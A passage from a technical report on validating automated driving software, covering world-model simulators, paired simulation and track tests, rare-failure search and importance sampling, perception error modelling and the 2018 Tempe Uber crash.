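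This result supports using NAVSIM to rank models by general driving ability, but it is weaker support for ranking them by safety. NAVSIM's collision term alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive score, partly because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that term. The Bench2Drive score also mixes safety with route completion. A vehicle that finishes the route after hitting a pedestrian scores 50, and one that stops safely halfway could score the same.

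A model called SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, for which Bench2Drive deducts points. That is doubtful, because SafeDrive had higher NAVSIM progress scores than the two models that moved ahead of it on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues also used a version of the Bench2Drive score that counts slow driving separately.

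In a simulator labelled "closed-loop", the other traffic may not react to the tested vehicle. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) credits NAVSIM with preserving interaction, but NAVSIM's recorded traffic does not respond to the tested vehicle. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests its driving model in AlpaSim, where the camera images follow the model's own path but the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and in Odyssey, whose 100 routes have non-reactive traffic. Evaluators should check separately whether the images, the vehicle's position and the other road users respond to the model's actions.

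### World models as simulators

A learned world model predicts how a scene will change. As a simulator, it takes recent images and the vehicle's next action and generates the images that follow. The driving software uses these images to choose another action, and the cycle repeats. The simulator can therefore produce views and events that nobody recorded.

Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the vehicle's actions, arrange the roads and other road users, or use written prompts to make changes such as adding snow. The model can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record.

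Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded residential cul-de-sac. The company announced the model in February 2026, two months before the San Antonio flood incident. The announcement includes no results from the simulated flood, so it does not show whether the simulator could have revealed the problem behind that incident.

The announcement also contains no measurements of realism. This omission matters most for Waymo's "what if" tests, which check, for example, whether the vehicle could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. The answer depends on what the other driver would have done, and the recording only shows how that driver behaved when the Waymo vehicle waited.

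A simulator can use a world model to generate images without using it to determine how traffic moves. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes the simulator Xiaomi uses for training, in which the world model receives the positions of obstacles and generates matching images. The simulator calculates the vehicle's path with a simple kinematic model that leaves out tyre forces, so it is poorly suited to testing a hard stop on a slippery road, however realistic the images look.

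Generated video can also get worse the longer it runs. On nuScenes, Xiaomi's six-camera videos had an image-distance score of 19.6 for 21 frames but 58.9 for 211 frames, where lower is better. Xiaomi also had the model outline a chosen object in successive frames. The overlap with the true outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.67 to 0.55 after 10 steps and to 0.17 after 30. This matters in a pedestrian test because the pedestrian needs to stay in the right place until the vehicle has stopped or hit her.

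### Whether the generated scene follows the vehicle's actions

Researchers often judge generated video by its Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares statistics of generated and real videos. A low FVD means the generated videos look realistic as a group, but it does not show whether the scene changes correctly when the vehicle brakes or turns. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) questions whether a lower FVD means a better simulator.

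In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in two open driving world models, Vista and Epona. They gave each model commands for 400 clips, covering eight kinds of manoeuvre. A separate model then estimated which manoeuvre and path each generated video showed.

| Measurement | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
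| Videos that showed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested time with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands much better. The model used to measure the paths has an average error of 0.77 metres on real video, which is too small to explain the gap. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the researchers used existing videos for Vista but generated their own for Epona. Comparing two models also cannot show how often a more realistic model is worse at following commands.

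In the original street scene, the vehicle needs 1 second to respond and 2.2 seconds to stop. The total of 3.2 seconds is twice Vista's limit and equal to Epona's. Both models were also poor at following commands to start or stop, and the pedestrian test depends on stopping. Neither would be suitable for testing whether the vehicle hits the pedestrian. Waymo's and Xiaomi's models may do much better, but an evaluator would need the same measurements for them to know.

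Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a world model, each of which also requires the levels below it.

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The videos look realistic and stable |
| L1 | Different actions lead to suitably different videos |
| L2 | The reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator rejects tests outside them |
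| L3 | The evaluator can tell a simulator error from a driving error |
| L4 | Results in simulation predict results in reality within the stated conditions |

Vista and Epona both reached L1. For L2, the researchers measured only the time limit. They did not compare the videos with measured vehicle physics, and neither model had a tested way of rejecting unsuitable scenarios. The proposed order of levels is reasonable, but nobody has shown that a simulator meeting all five gives reliable safety results.

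### Xiaomi's comparison with real vehicles

Xiaomi provides some evidence of the kind L4 requires. It tested six versions of its driving policy in the world model and in real vehicles, and reports that both tests ranked them in the same order. The correlation was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, presumably negative because higher simulation scores went with fewer problems on the road.

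Six versions are too few for a precise estimate. By a standard calculation, the 95% range for the stronger correlation runs from about −0.24 to −0.99. Xiaomi also reports the correlations without the underlying failure counts, so readers cannot check whether the simulator understates risk. A simulator that found exactly half of each version's failures would understate the risk of all six even though it ranked them perfectly.

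Developers also use the world model *X-World 1.6* (2026) for both testing and training, but the evidence for it is thinner. Internal road testers noticed improvements in a policy trained with it, but the paper gives no road-test figures. Ranking two versions correctly in simulation helps a developer choose between them, but a safety case must also show how often the chosen version fails.

### Shared training data and shared blind spots

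A world model learns mostly from recordings of competent human drivers, which contain many examples of slowing down behind a queue and very few of accelerating towards one. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. A faulty driving policy is more likely to take these rare actions, so the world model may be least reliable as a simulator when the policy makes a mistake.

A world model used as a simulator can be more likely to miss a driving policy's mistakes if both were trained on the same data. Suppose both learned from one fleet's recordings, which show shallow puddles but no deep floods. The policy treats a flood as a wet road and drives on. The world model may then show the vehicle getting through safely, so the policy passes the test.

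A simulator can be accurate overall and still miss the scenes in which the driving policy would fail. Suppose it represents 95% of 1,000 scenes correctly, and the policy would fail in 50 of the 1,000 on the road. If the simulator's 50 errors are spread at random, it represents about 47 or 48 of the failures correctly, but if the errors fall on the same 50 scenes where the policy would fail, testing in the simulator may find none of them.

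Developers can reduce the overlap by adding data from elsewhere. For events its fleet has never encountered, Waymo relies on the general videos used to train Genie 3, but ordinary videos contain no lidar, so the simulated lidar return from an elephant, for example, is an extrapolation. Xiaomi added crashes and dangerous manoeuvres from CARLA and other graphics software, and hazards that a video generator produced from 10,000 real clips. These additions cover more situations, but the world model may also learn any errors in the software that generated them.

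Training a driving policy inside the world model creates a further risk, because the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. For example, if simulated pedestrians always step back when a vehicle comes close, the policy may learn to keep going. Xiaomi reports that after such training, its policy had a collision rate of 0.4% on 1,000 test scenes (about 4 collisions), compared with 1.2% (about 12) for the best alternative. But the paper's examples from the test show images from the world model, so the policy was apparently tested in the same simulator it was trained in.

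An evaluator can look for shared blind spots by testing the simulator on recordings kept out of both training sets. The evaluator can also repeat failed and borderline scenarios in a simulator built from different data. Another test is to command actions that a good driver would avoid. For example, if the vehicle accelerates towards a stationary car, the simulation should end in a crash.

### One hundred paired tests

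The most direct evidence comes from running the same test in simulation and on a track. For instance, the test team drives the vehicle towards a soft pedestrian dummy and measures the vehicle's speed, the road grip, the light and the dummy's path. The team then enters these values into the simulator and runs the same software version. Like any test of a learned model, both need several repeats.

Suppose 100 such pairs give these results.

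| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 90 | 5 |
| Fails in simulation | 1 | 4 |

Simulation and track results agree in 94 of the 100 tests, mainly because failures are rare. The vehicle passes 91 of the track tests, so a simulator that always reported a pass would agree with the track in 91.

The vehicle failed nine times on the track, and simulation found four of those failures, or 44%. With only nine failures, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. Simulated failures were fairly reliable, since four out of five also happened on the track. Simulated passes were less reassuring than they look, because 5 of the 95 were failures on the track. At that rate, about 500 of every 9,500 simulated passes from the same mix of tests would be failures in reality.

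An evaluator should therefore report the share of real failures that simulation finds, as well as overall agreement. An evaluator can use these figures to correct the simulated failure rate from 5% to 9%, but only while the mix of scenarios and the kinds of failure stay the same. A new software version can change both.

Track tests also do not fully reproduce road conditions. A dummy moves more smoothly than a child, and a track is usually less cluttered than a road. The evaluator can extend the comparison by rebuilding real incidents in the simulator and checking whether the same software fails there too.

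### Error limits for each class of scenario

The 44% figure is an average, and a simulator may be good at some scenarios and useless for others. The same 100 tests might divide like this:

| Class of scenario | Tests | Failures on the track | Found in simulation | Simulated failures that passed on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following and cut-ins | 60 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pedestrians by day | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
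| Pedestrians at night on wet roads | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The simulator missed every failure at night on wet roads, so its results for that class should not count as evidence of safety. The other classes look better, but they contain only four real failures in total. Even with no disagreements in 60 tests, the true rate of disagreement could be almost 5%. The team should add tests near the boundary between passing and failing, where simulation and track results are most likely to differ.

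Measuring distances gives more information than counting passes. Suppose the simulated stopping point is within 1.5 metres of the real one in 95% of dry tests, but only within 4 metres in 95% of wet ones. If the simulated vehicle stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian, the pass is fairly convincing on a dry road. On a wet road, the real vehicle might hit her, so the evaluator needs a track test or a larger margin. Estimates of rare crash rates, including those from importance sampling, have the same errors if they rely on the same simulator.

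When the two results in a pair disagree, the team can look for the cause by running the perception software on the sensor data from the track. If the software loses the pedestrian in that data but detects her in simulation, the simulated images are probably too clear. If perception works equally well in both but the real vehicle stops later, the fault is more likely in the simulated brakes, tyres or delays, as with the excessive tyre forces in the J-turn simulations.

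### The UN credibility framework

Authorities need a way to decide which simulated results to accept. According to a May 2026 summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's draft guidance on automated driving explains test environments, including frameworks for judging whether a simulation is credible. The guidance supports planned UN rules and adds no obligations of its own.

The UN's earlier guidelines list five properties for assessing a simulation toolchain, meaning all the linked models and programs. Capability is what the toolchain can represent, and accuracy is how closely it reproduces measured data. Correctness is whether the data and algorithms are sound, and usability covers the training and experience that staff need. Fitness for purpose is whether the toolchain suits the assessment and ODD. Paired tests are mainly evidence of accuracy. The manufacturer must also document who built the models,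 which versions it used and how uncertain the results are.

This framework was developed around conventional simulators, whose engineers can check a tyre model against tyre measurements. Oefinger and colleagues argue that no existing accreditation procedure covers generative world models, which have no separate tyre model to check. An authority could still apply the five properties to such a model, but would need to add tests of how it responds to actions and which data it shares with the driving policy.

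The UN working papers also allow an assessor to use simulation for confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's claims. These tests may be at or beyond the edge of the ODD, but they must be within the toolchain's scope and capability. In the 100-test example, tests of following and cut-ins could qualify once the manufacturer had paired more failures. Scenarios with pedestrians at night on wet roads would not qualify, so the assessor would have to test them on a track.

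## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they happen

Even an accurate simulator will seldom show a rare failure if the evaluator only runs ordinary traffic. The evaluator needs to find situations in which the vehicle crashes, so that developers can fix the cause, and separately to estimate how often such crashes will happen on the road. A search that makes the vehicle crash in 95% of runs may be good at finding failures, but that percentage is not an estimate of the crash rate on the road, because the search selects dangerous situations.

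### Searching with an optimiser

An optimiser uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. In the street scene, it could work like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a risk score, such as the smallest gap between the vehicle and the pedestrian during a run.
2. The simulator runs 50 concrete scenarios with random speeds, distances and lighting.
3. The optimiser keeps the ten with the smallest gaps and changes their values slightly to create 50 new scenarios.
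4. The simulator runs these, and the cycle repeats until the vehicle hits the pedestrian or the computing budget runs out.

An optimiser can search for failures by scoring each scene on the gap the vehicle keeps. This works well if the gap shrinks gradually as the scenes get harder. But a learned policy may keep a comfortable gap in every scene except the few that contain a misleading shadow, and then the optimiser can't use the scores to find those scenes.

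### Adaptive stress testing

Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a search for the most likely way to reach a failure, and demonstrates it on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to road vehicles. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used a version with these steps:

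1. At each moment of a simulated run, a search agent adds an error to the position at which the driving system perceives the nearest vehicle.
2. The agent's score falls with each error, and falls further for unlikely errors.
3. If the run ends without a collision, the agent receives a large penalty, which grows with the smallest gap between the vehicles.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to raise its score, and the next run begins.

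Suppose two sequences of ten perception errors both cause a collision. In the first, every error is 2 standard deviations from zero, and in the second, every error is 4. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the first sequence is about 10²⁶ times as likely, so an agent searching for the most likely collision will choose it. But real perception errors often last several frames, and a model that assumes independent errors greatly underestimates how often such long errors occur.

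Warner and colleagues tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in. They compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling. The diffusion method starts with ordinary error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and trains a generative model on them. It then repeats the process with new sequences from that model.

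| Method | Runs after training | Share that ended in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 2,000 | 0% | Not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Both searches also needed 1,000 training runs, which are not included in the computation figures. Adaptive stress testing found collisions with far less computation, but they were mostly much the same and depended on much less likely errors. The diffusion method found more varied collisions, caused by errors about as likely as those in ordinary simulation. The planner chooses paths by a hierarchy of rules, so the study does not show how either method would perform on a learned policy.

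Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to rediscover the same types of failure and to find failures that the vehicle could not have avoided. When they added knowledge about driving to the search agent's score, the search found a wider range of failures.

### Traffic that tries to cause a crash

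A search can also control the other road users. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained adversarial traffic agents, which are simulated drivers that try to make the tested vehicle crash:

1. A neural network receives the positions and speeds of the tested vehicle and the vehicles around it.
2. Every tenth of a second, it chooses a lane change or one of 31 accelerations for each of the eight nearest vehicles.
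3. The network scores 20 points if the tested vehicle crashes and nothing otherwise.
4. Training reinforces the choices that led to crashes.

In most moments of a drive, nothing the other vehicles do could soon cause a crash, so the network learns nothing from those moments. The researchers discarded them, which removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, but the same algorithm failed when trained on all the data.

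### Generators guided by earlier failures

Other methods look at how a policy failed before they create the next scenario. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, use this procedure:

1. The policy drives in simulation while software records which parts of the image influence it, how uncertain its commands are and how abruptly they change.
2. A vision-language model examines the suspicious moments and describes what went wrong, such as reacting late to an oncoming car.
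3. A language model writes a scenario that targets this weakness.
4. Software checks that the scenario runs and obeys physics and traffic rules, then repairs or rejects it if it does not.
5. Developers retrain the policy with the accepted scenarios, and the cycle begins again.

TransFuser, one of the driving models they tested, succeeded in 31% of the test scenarios before retraining and 88% afterwards. Retraining on scenarios from the better of two competing generators raised its success rate to 65%. But the researchers built the test set by pooling scenarios from the methods they were comparing, so part of the gain may come from training on similar scenes. The method also depends on the vision-language model's diagnosis, which can be wrong in the same way as a driving model's explanation of its own behaviour.

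### Crashes that say little about the vehicle

Suppose a search makes the pedestrian step out 5 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 mph. With a reaction time of half a second, the vehicle covers 6.7 metres before it starts to brake. No driver could avoid this crash, so it does not show how well the policy responds. The evaluator can filter out such cases by running a reference driver model in the same scenario. As with the Santa Monica collision, the run should begin before the pedestrian is visible.

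Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions found by the diffusion method as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared. That label is debatable, because the required braking passed this limit an average of only 0.23 seconds before impact, when almost any vehicle about to hit something would need to brake impossibly hard. Time to collision had fallen below the warning level of 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before impact, so a truck that braked then might have avoided some of the four.

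A crash can also depend on behaviour that no real road user would show. In one of the crashes that Feng and colleagues found, three cars worked together to surround the tested vehicle. If real drivers made each of the three moves independently, once in 10,000 opportunities, all three would coincide once in a trillion, so fixing that failure would do almost nothing for road safety.

Plausibility is hard to judge by intuition. The *SPHINX* filter is meant to reject vehicles forced to drive the wrong way, but real drivers sometimes do this, and one of the study's five test scenes includes a wrong-way driver. Road data make a better filter. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones by crash type, reaction time and severity of braking, and its generator matched the real crashes more closely than the alternatives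 did. However, crash records may include few crashes that an automated vehicle provokes, for instance by braking for no reason.

### Why ordinary simulation needs so many runs

To estimate a crash rate, an evaluator could simulate ordinary encounters and count the crashes. If the crash probability is p, then N runs produce about Np crashes, and chance makes that number vary by about √(Np). The relative error ε is therefore about 1/√(Np), which gives:

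N ≈ 1 ÷ (p × ε²)

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) use the same rule in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. The number of runs needed is 1 divided by the product of the crash probability and the square of the relative error. For a crash probability of one in a million per encounter and a relative error of 10%, this is 1 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.1²), or 100 million runs. These would produce about 100 crashes, give or take 10. At 30 seconds per run, testing each software version would take 95 years on one simulator or five weeks on 1,000.

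Collecting more ordinary driving data is a slow way to find rare failures or estimate how often they happen. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash between one in a billion and one in a million per time step, and shows that even extremely large datasets give noisy estimates at such low rates.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more common in the test, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of encounter x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. Let C(x) be 1 if the encounter ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The crash probability is:

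Σ p(x) × C(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × C(x)

The right-hand side is an average over encounters drawn from the test, so the evaluator weights each crash by p(x) ÷ q(x), adds up the weights and divides by the number of runs.

Suppose dangerous cut-ins occur once in 100,000 encounters and 10% of them end in a crash, so the true crash probability is one in a million. The evaluator simulates 2,000 encounters and puts a dangerous cut-in into half of them. Cut-ins are now 50,000 times as common as on the road, so each crash has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002. The 1,000 cut-ins produce about 100 crashes, and the estimate is:

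100 × 0.00002 ÷ 2,000 = 0.000001

This is the right answer, with a relative error of about 10%, from 2,000 runs instead of 100 million.

The 10% does not include error in the estimated frequency of dangerous cut-ins. If the evaluator estimated one in 100,000 from ten such cut-ins in a million recorded encounters, the true frequency could be from about half to nearly twice that. The crash estimate would then be wrong by the same factor, and running more simulations would not correct it.

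The gains are usually much smaller in realistic traffic. A run contains many choices by many road users, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all those choices. If the test doubles the probability of 20 separate manoeuvres, a run that contains them all has a weight of about one millionth. Weights then differ so much between runs that a few crashes can largely determine the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* explains that this problem has limited many methods to short scenes with few moving road users.

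O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to test an end-to-end driving model on a simulated motorway. Each round of the method simulates traffic, picks out the most dangerous runs (typically the worst 1 to 20%), and makes similar traffic more common in the next round. Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as frequent as in ordinary simulation.

### A failure in the encounters nobody suspected

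Importance sampling requires the evaluator to know roughly where the failures are, and with a learned policy they may not. Suppose the policy in the example has a second failure. In one ordinary encounter in a million, with no other vehicle close by, it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and swerves off the road. The true crash probability is now two in a million.

The test contains 1,000 ordinary encounters, so the chance that it includes this failure is about 1 in 1,000. In about 999 of every 1,000 such tests, the estimate stays at about one in a million, half the true value, and the calculated error stays at about 10%. In the remaining test, the crash has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 1,000 in a million. The average over many tests would be correct, but an evaluator who runs the test once will almost certainly report about half the true risk.

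*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a method can miss a region of failure, and so underestimate the probability of failure, without any warning in the results. In a numerical example with two regions of failure, a simple cross-entropy method found only one. It underestimated the probability by about 50%, while its reported relative error was often below 5%. Another common method, which repeatedly copies and varies the runs that come closest to failure, gave an estimate 30 to 40% too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found the same weakness in an example with three regions. Neither example involved driving.

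To make dangerous encounters more common, evaluators usually measure danger by small gaps and high closing speeds. These measures can miss failures caused by the shortcuts described earlier, which can happen even when the gap and closing speed look safe. Hand-written planners can have hidden failures too.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to report the two kinds of encounter separately.

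| Encounters | Runs | Crashes | Crash probability per encounter on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins | 1,000 | 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 in a million |
| All others | 1,000 | 0 | Anything up to about 3,000 in a million |

The ranges are at 95% confidence and assume that the frequency of cut-ins is known. They require no extra runs, and they show that the test has hardly examined ordinary encounters. The evaluator would need about 3 million ordinary runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the shadow failure at least once. Measuring its rate to within 10% would again take 100 million.

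Another remedy is to search for failures first and then estimate how often they happen. The evaluator uses several different search methods, then gives each type of failure they find its own share of the test runs. If there are ten types like the cut-in, the test needs about 10,000 runs to produce 100 crashes of each. In the example by Arief and colleagues, a sampler with two centres, one for each region of failure, performed well. Failures that every search missed remain hidden, and high scores on the coverage measures described earlier do not rule out such failures.

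Evaluators can also spread the test runs more widely, so that they occasionally include situations far from the known failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* does this with heavy-tailed distributions, which make extreme values more likely. This method found the third region more reliably in that small example, but a street scene has far more variables to spread the runs across.

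Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper limit on the failure probability instead of a best estimate. Their method treats every situation as a possible failure unless the tests rule it out. For a simulated car that follows another by a simple formula, the method took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary simulation. The upper limit is guaranteed only if a vehicle that fails in one situation also fails in every more extreme one. A learned policy can easily break this rule, for example by braking for an abrupt cut-in but missing a gentle one.

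### The dense reinforcement learning study

A 2023 *Nature* study by Feng and colleagues combined adversarial traffic with importance sampling. The simulated vehicles normally follow patterns from recorded human driving. At critical moments, the system picks the vehicle most able to cause a crash, and a neural network sets the probability that it makes a dangerous move. Because the system records how much it changed each probability, it can weight every crash correctly. Changing the probabilities at only a few moments keeps the weights from varying too widely.

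The network is trained to make the estimate more precise, not to cause as many crashes as possible. The researchers found that it must not learn only from traffic it controls. If it never tries a move that would cause a crash, that crash never appears in its training data, and the test underestimates the risk. They therefore collected training data with a fixed 1% probability of a dangerous move at critical moments.

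The table shows how many runs each method needed for a 90% confidence range of plus or minus 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary simulation | Dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
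| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

These counts exclude the runs used to train the network. On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles whose positions it received by radio, so the tests did not cover its ability to detect traffic. The track tests also used a simplified traffic model, and the car ran conventional path-planning software instead of a learned policy.

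For the 400-metre motorway, the team checked its estimate against 234 million ordinary simulated runs, and the crash rates agreed. At the reported rate, those runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the check could have missed a hidden failure that raised the rate by a fifth. The check also required the large number of runs that the method is meant to avoid, so an evaluator of a new learned policy would not have this comparison. The method could still miss failures that occur in moments it classes as uncritical.

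### Comparing the estimates with real roads

Feng and colleagues compared their simulated results with other simulated results. More recent work has tried to relate simulated crash rates to real ones. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that the planner in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, would crash 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, based on about 6,000 runs with perfect perception. That is about 2,000 times the human rate used in the study. The comparison does not show whether Autoware would crash that often on real streets or whether the simulated traffic is unrealistically aggressive.

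*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until the mix of crash types matches road statistics. It assumes that doubling a mistake's frequency doubles the crashes it causes. The adjustment makes the surrounding traffic more realistic but does not test the estimate for the automated vehicle.

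*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) comes closest to checking simulated crash rates against road data. When simulated human drivers varied their behaviour according to a normal distribution, they had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. At the real rate of about two per million miles, they would have had about 70. A distribution with more extreme behaviour gave crash rates consistent with road data for both human-driven and automated vehicles. An evaluator who models traffic with a normal distribution could therefore badly underestimate risk, even if the sampling works well. But matching general crash rates does not show that the method can predict the rate for one company's software.

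No published study appears to have compared an accelerated estimate for an automated driving system with its crash rate on public roads. A developer with a large fleet could do this by recording its prediction before release. The fleet of 3,000 vehicles in the earlier example has about 11 million encounters a year. It would have 11 crashes in that time according to the cut-in estimate, but about 22 at the true rate, which includes the shadow failure. A year of driving would usually reveal the difference if the developer did not change the software during it.

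## When sensing and software fail together

Several of the accelerated tests in the previous section left sensing out and gave the planner the positions of other vehicles. On real roads, the planner has to work with a perception system that may detect objects late, lose them intermittently or put them in the wrong place. An evaluator cannot approve perception first and planning afterwards, because the harm from a missed object depends on where it is, how long perception misses it and what the planner does in the meantime.

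### Half a second, with different outcomes

In the street scene, the vehicle is travelling at 30 mph when the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. Assume that the perception system produces a list of objects ten times a second, and that 0.3 seconds after detecting her, the vehicle starts braking at 6 metres per second squared.

| What perception misses | What the planner does | Result |
|---|---|---|
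| Nothing | Brakes | Stops 6 metres short |
| A parked car 60 metres away, for 2 seconds | Brakes for the pedestrian as usual | Stops 6 metres short |
| The pedestrian, for the first 0.2 seconds | Brakes when she appears | Stops 3 metres short |
| The pedestrian, for the first 0.5 seconds | Brakes when she appears | Hits her at about 7 mph |
| The pedestrian, from 0.5 to 1 second after she steps out | Remembers her and keeps braking | Stops 6 metres short |
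| The pedestrian, from 0.5 to 1 second after she steps out | Releases the brakes, then needs another 0.3 seconds to resume | Hits her at about 15 mph |

Perception's longest error is in the second row, where it does no harm. In the last two rows perception produces the same output, and the planner alone determines whether the vehicle hits her. But a planner that keeps every lost object in memory will also brake for objects that perception falsely detected. The right length of memory depends on how often perception loses real objects and how often it detects false ones, so the evaluator has to test perception and the planner together.

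### Modelling the errors of perception

A perception error model is a statistical description of what the perception system misses, invents or misplaces, and for how long. An evaluator can build and use one in these steps:

1. Run the perception software on recorded drives and compare its output with accurate labels, made by people or by slower software that can look at later frames too.
2. Group the errors by conditions that affect them, such as distance, rain, light and how much of the object is hidden.
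3. Fit the chance of each kind of error in each group, and the distribution of how long it lasts.
4. In a simulator that knows the true position of every object, add errors drawn from the model before passing the objects to the planner.
5. Run each scenario many times in closed loop.

How long misses last matters as much as how often they occur. If a detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses her in five given frames in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If it still misses 10% of frames but each miss is followed by another 80% of the time, that chance is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%. Five missed frames at the start are enough to cause the collision in the table, so a model with independent errors would understate this risk by a factor of about 4,000.

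The method needs much less computation than rendering camera images, but it reproduces only the kinds of error that the recordings contained. Retraining the perception software makes the error model outdated. A pure end-to-end model has no list of objects to corrupt, so the evaluator has to alter the sensor data instead.

### Scoring perception by what the planner does

Conventional perception scores count the objects a detector found, missed and falsely reported, while planner-centred metrics measure how much those errors change the driving. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, ran a learned planner twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each time, the planner gave a probability for every position the vehicle might move to. Their score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between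 the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as the difference between them increases.

This score barely changes when the system misses a distant parked car, but it can change a lot when the system misses a pedestrian in the lane. When the researchers picked scenes where this score and a standard one disagreed, people agreed with this score 79% of the time.

A bad planner can make perception look good on this test. If the planner would drive on even with the pedestrian detected, failing to detect her produces zero divergence, although the vehicle is about to hit her. The test is also open-loop. An evaluator should use such a score to find perception errors that matter, then run those scenes in closed loop and record the stopping distance and impact speed.

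### Tempe, 2018: detected but not tracked

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had cameras, radar and lidar. The NTSB reconstructed how the system perceived her in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
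|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Vehicle, from radar | No predicted path |
| 5.2 seconds | Unknown object, from lidar | Nowhere, as if stationary |
| 4.2 seconds | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 seconds | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 seconds | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 1.5 seconds | Unknown | Nowhere, but now partly in the vehicle's path |
| 1.2 seconds | Bicycle | Into the vehicle's path |

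Every time the system reclassified her, it discarded her motion history. Without that history it could not calculate her speed, so it treated her as stationary. When it briefly kept one label, it assumed she was travelling along the next lane as a vehicle would. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The detector would have scored well on a metric that only checked whether it found an object at the pedestrian's position, and the predicted paths were plausible for a stationary object or a vehicle in its lane. The failure was in the information passed between the detection and prediction stages. At 44 mph, the vehicle could have stopped in time by braking at 7 metres per second squared, starting 1.4 seconds before it would have reached her at that speed. The system therefore had about four seconds after the first detection to work out that she was crossing.

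When the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms caused unnecessary hard braking. Constant braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment of recognition would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 17, although real brakes take time to build up. The developers had in effect used the planner to compensate for unreliable perception, but in this case perception was right and the delay made the crash worse.

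The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of operators. Uber told the board that in a simulation of the crash, revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran that simulation itself, but the result fits the timeline, in which the sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to brake.

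A test for this kind of fault should change the label on a single object every few tenths of a second while the object's true path stays smooth. The vehicle passes if it keeps its estimate of the object's speed through the changes.

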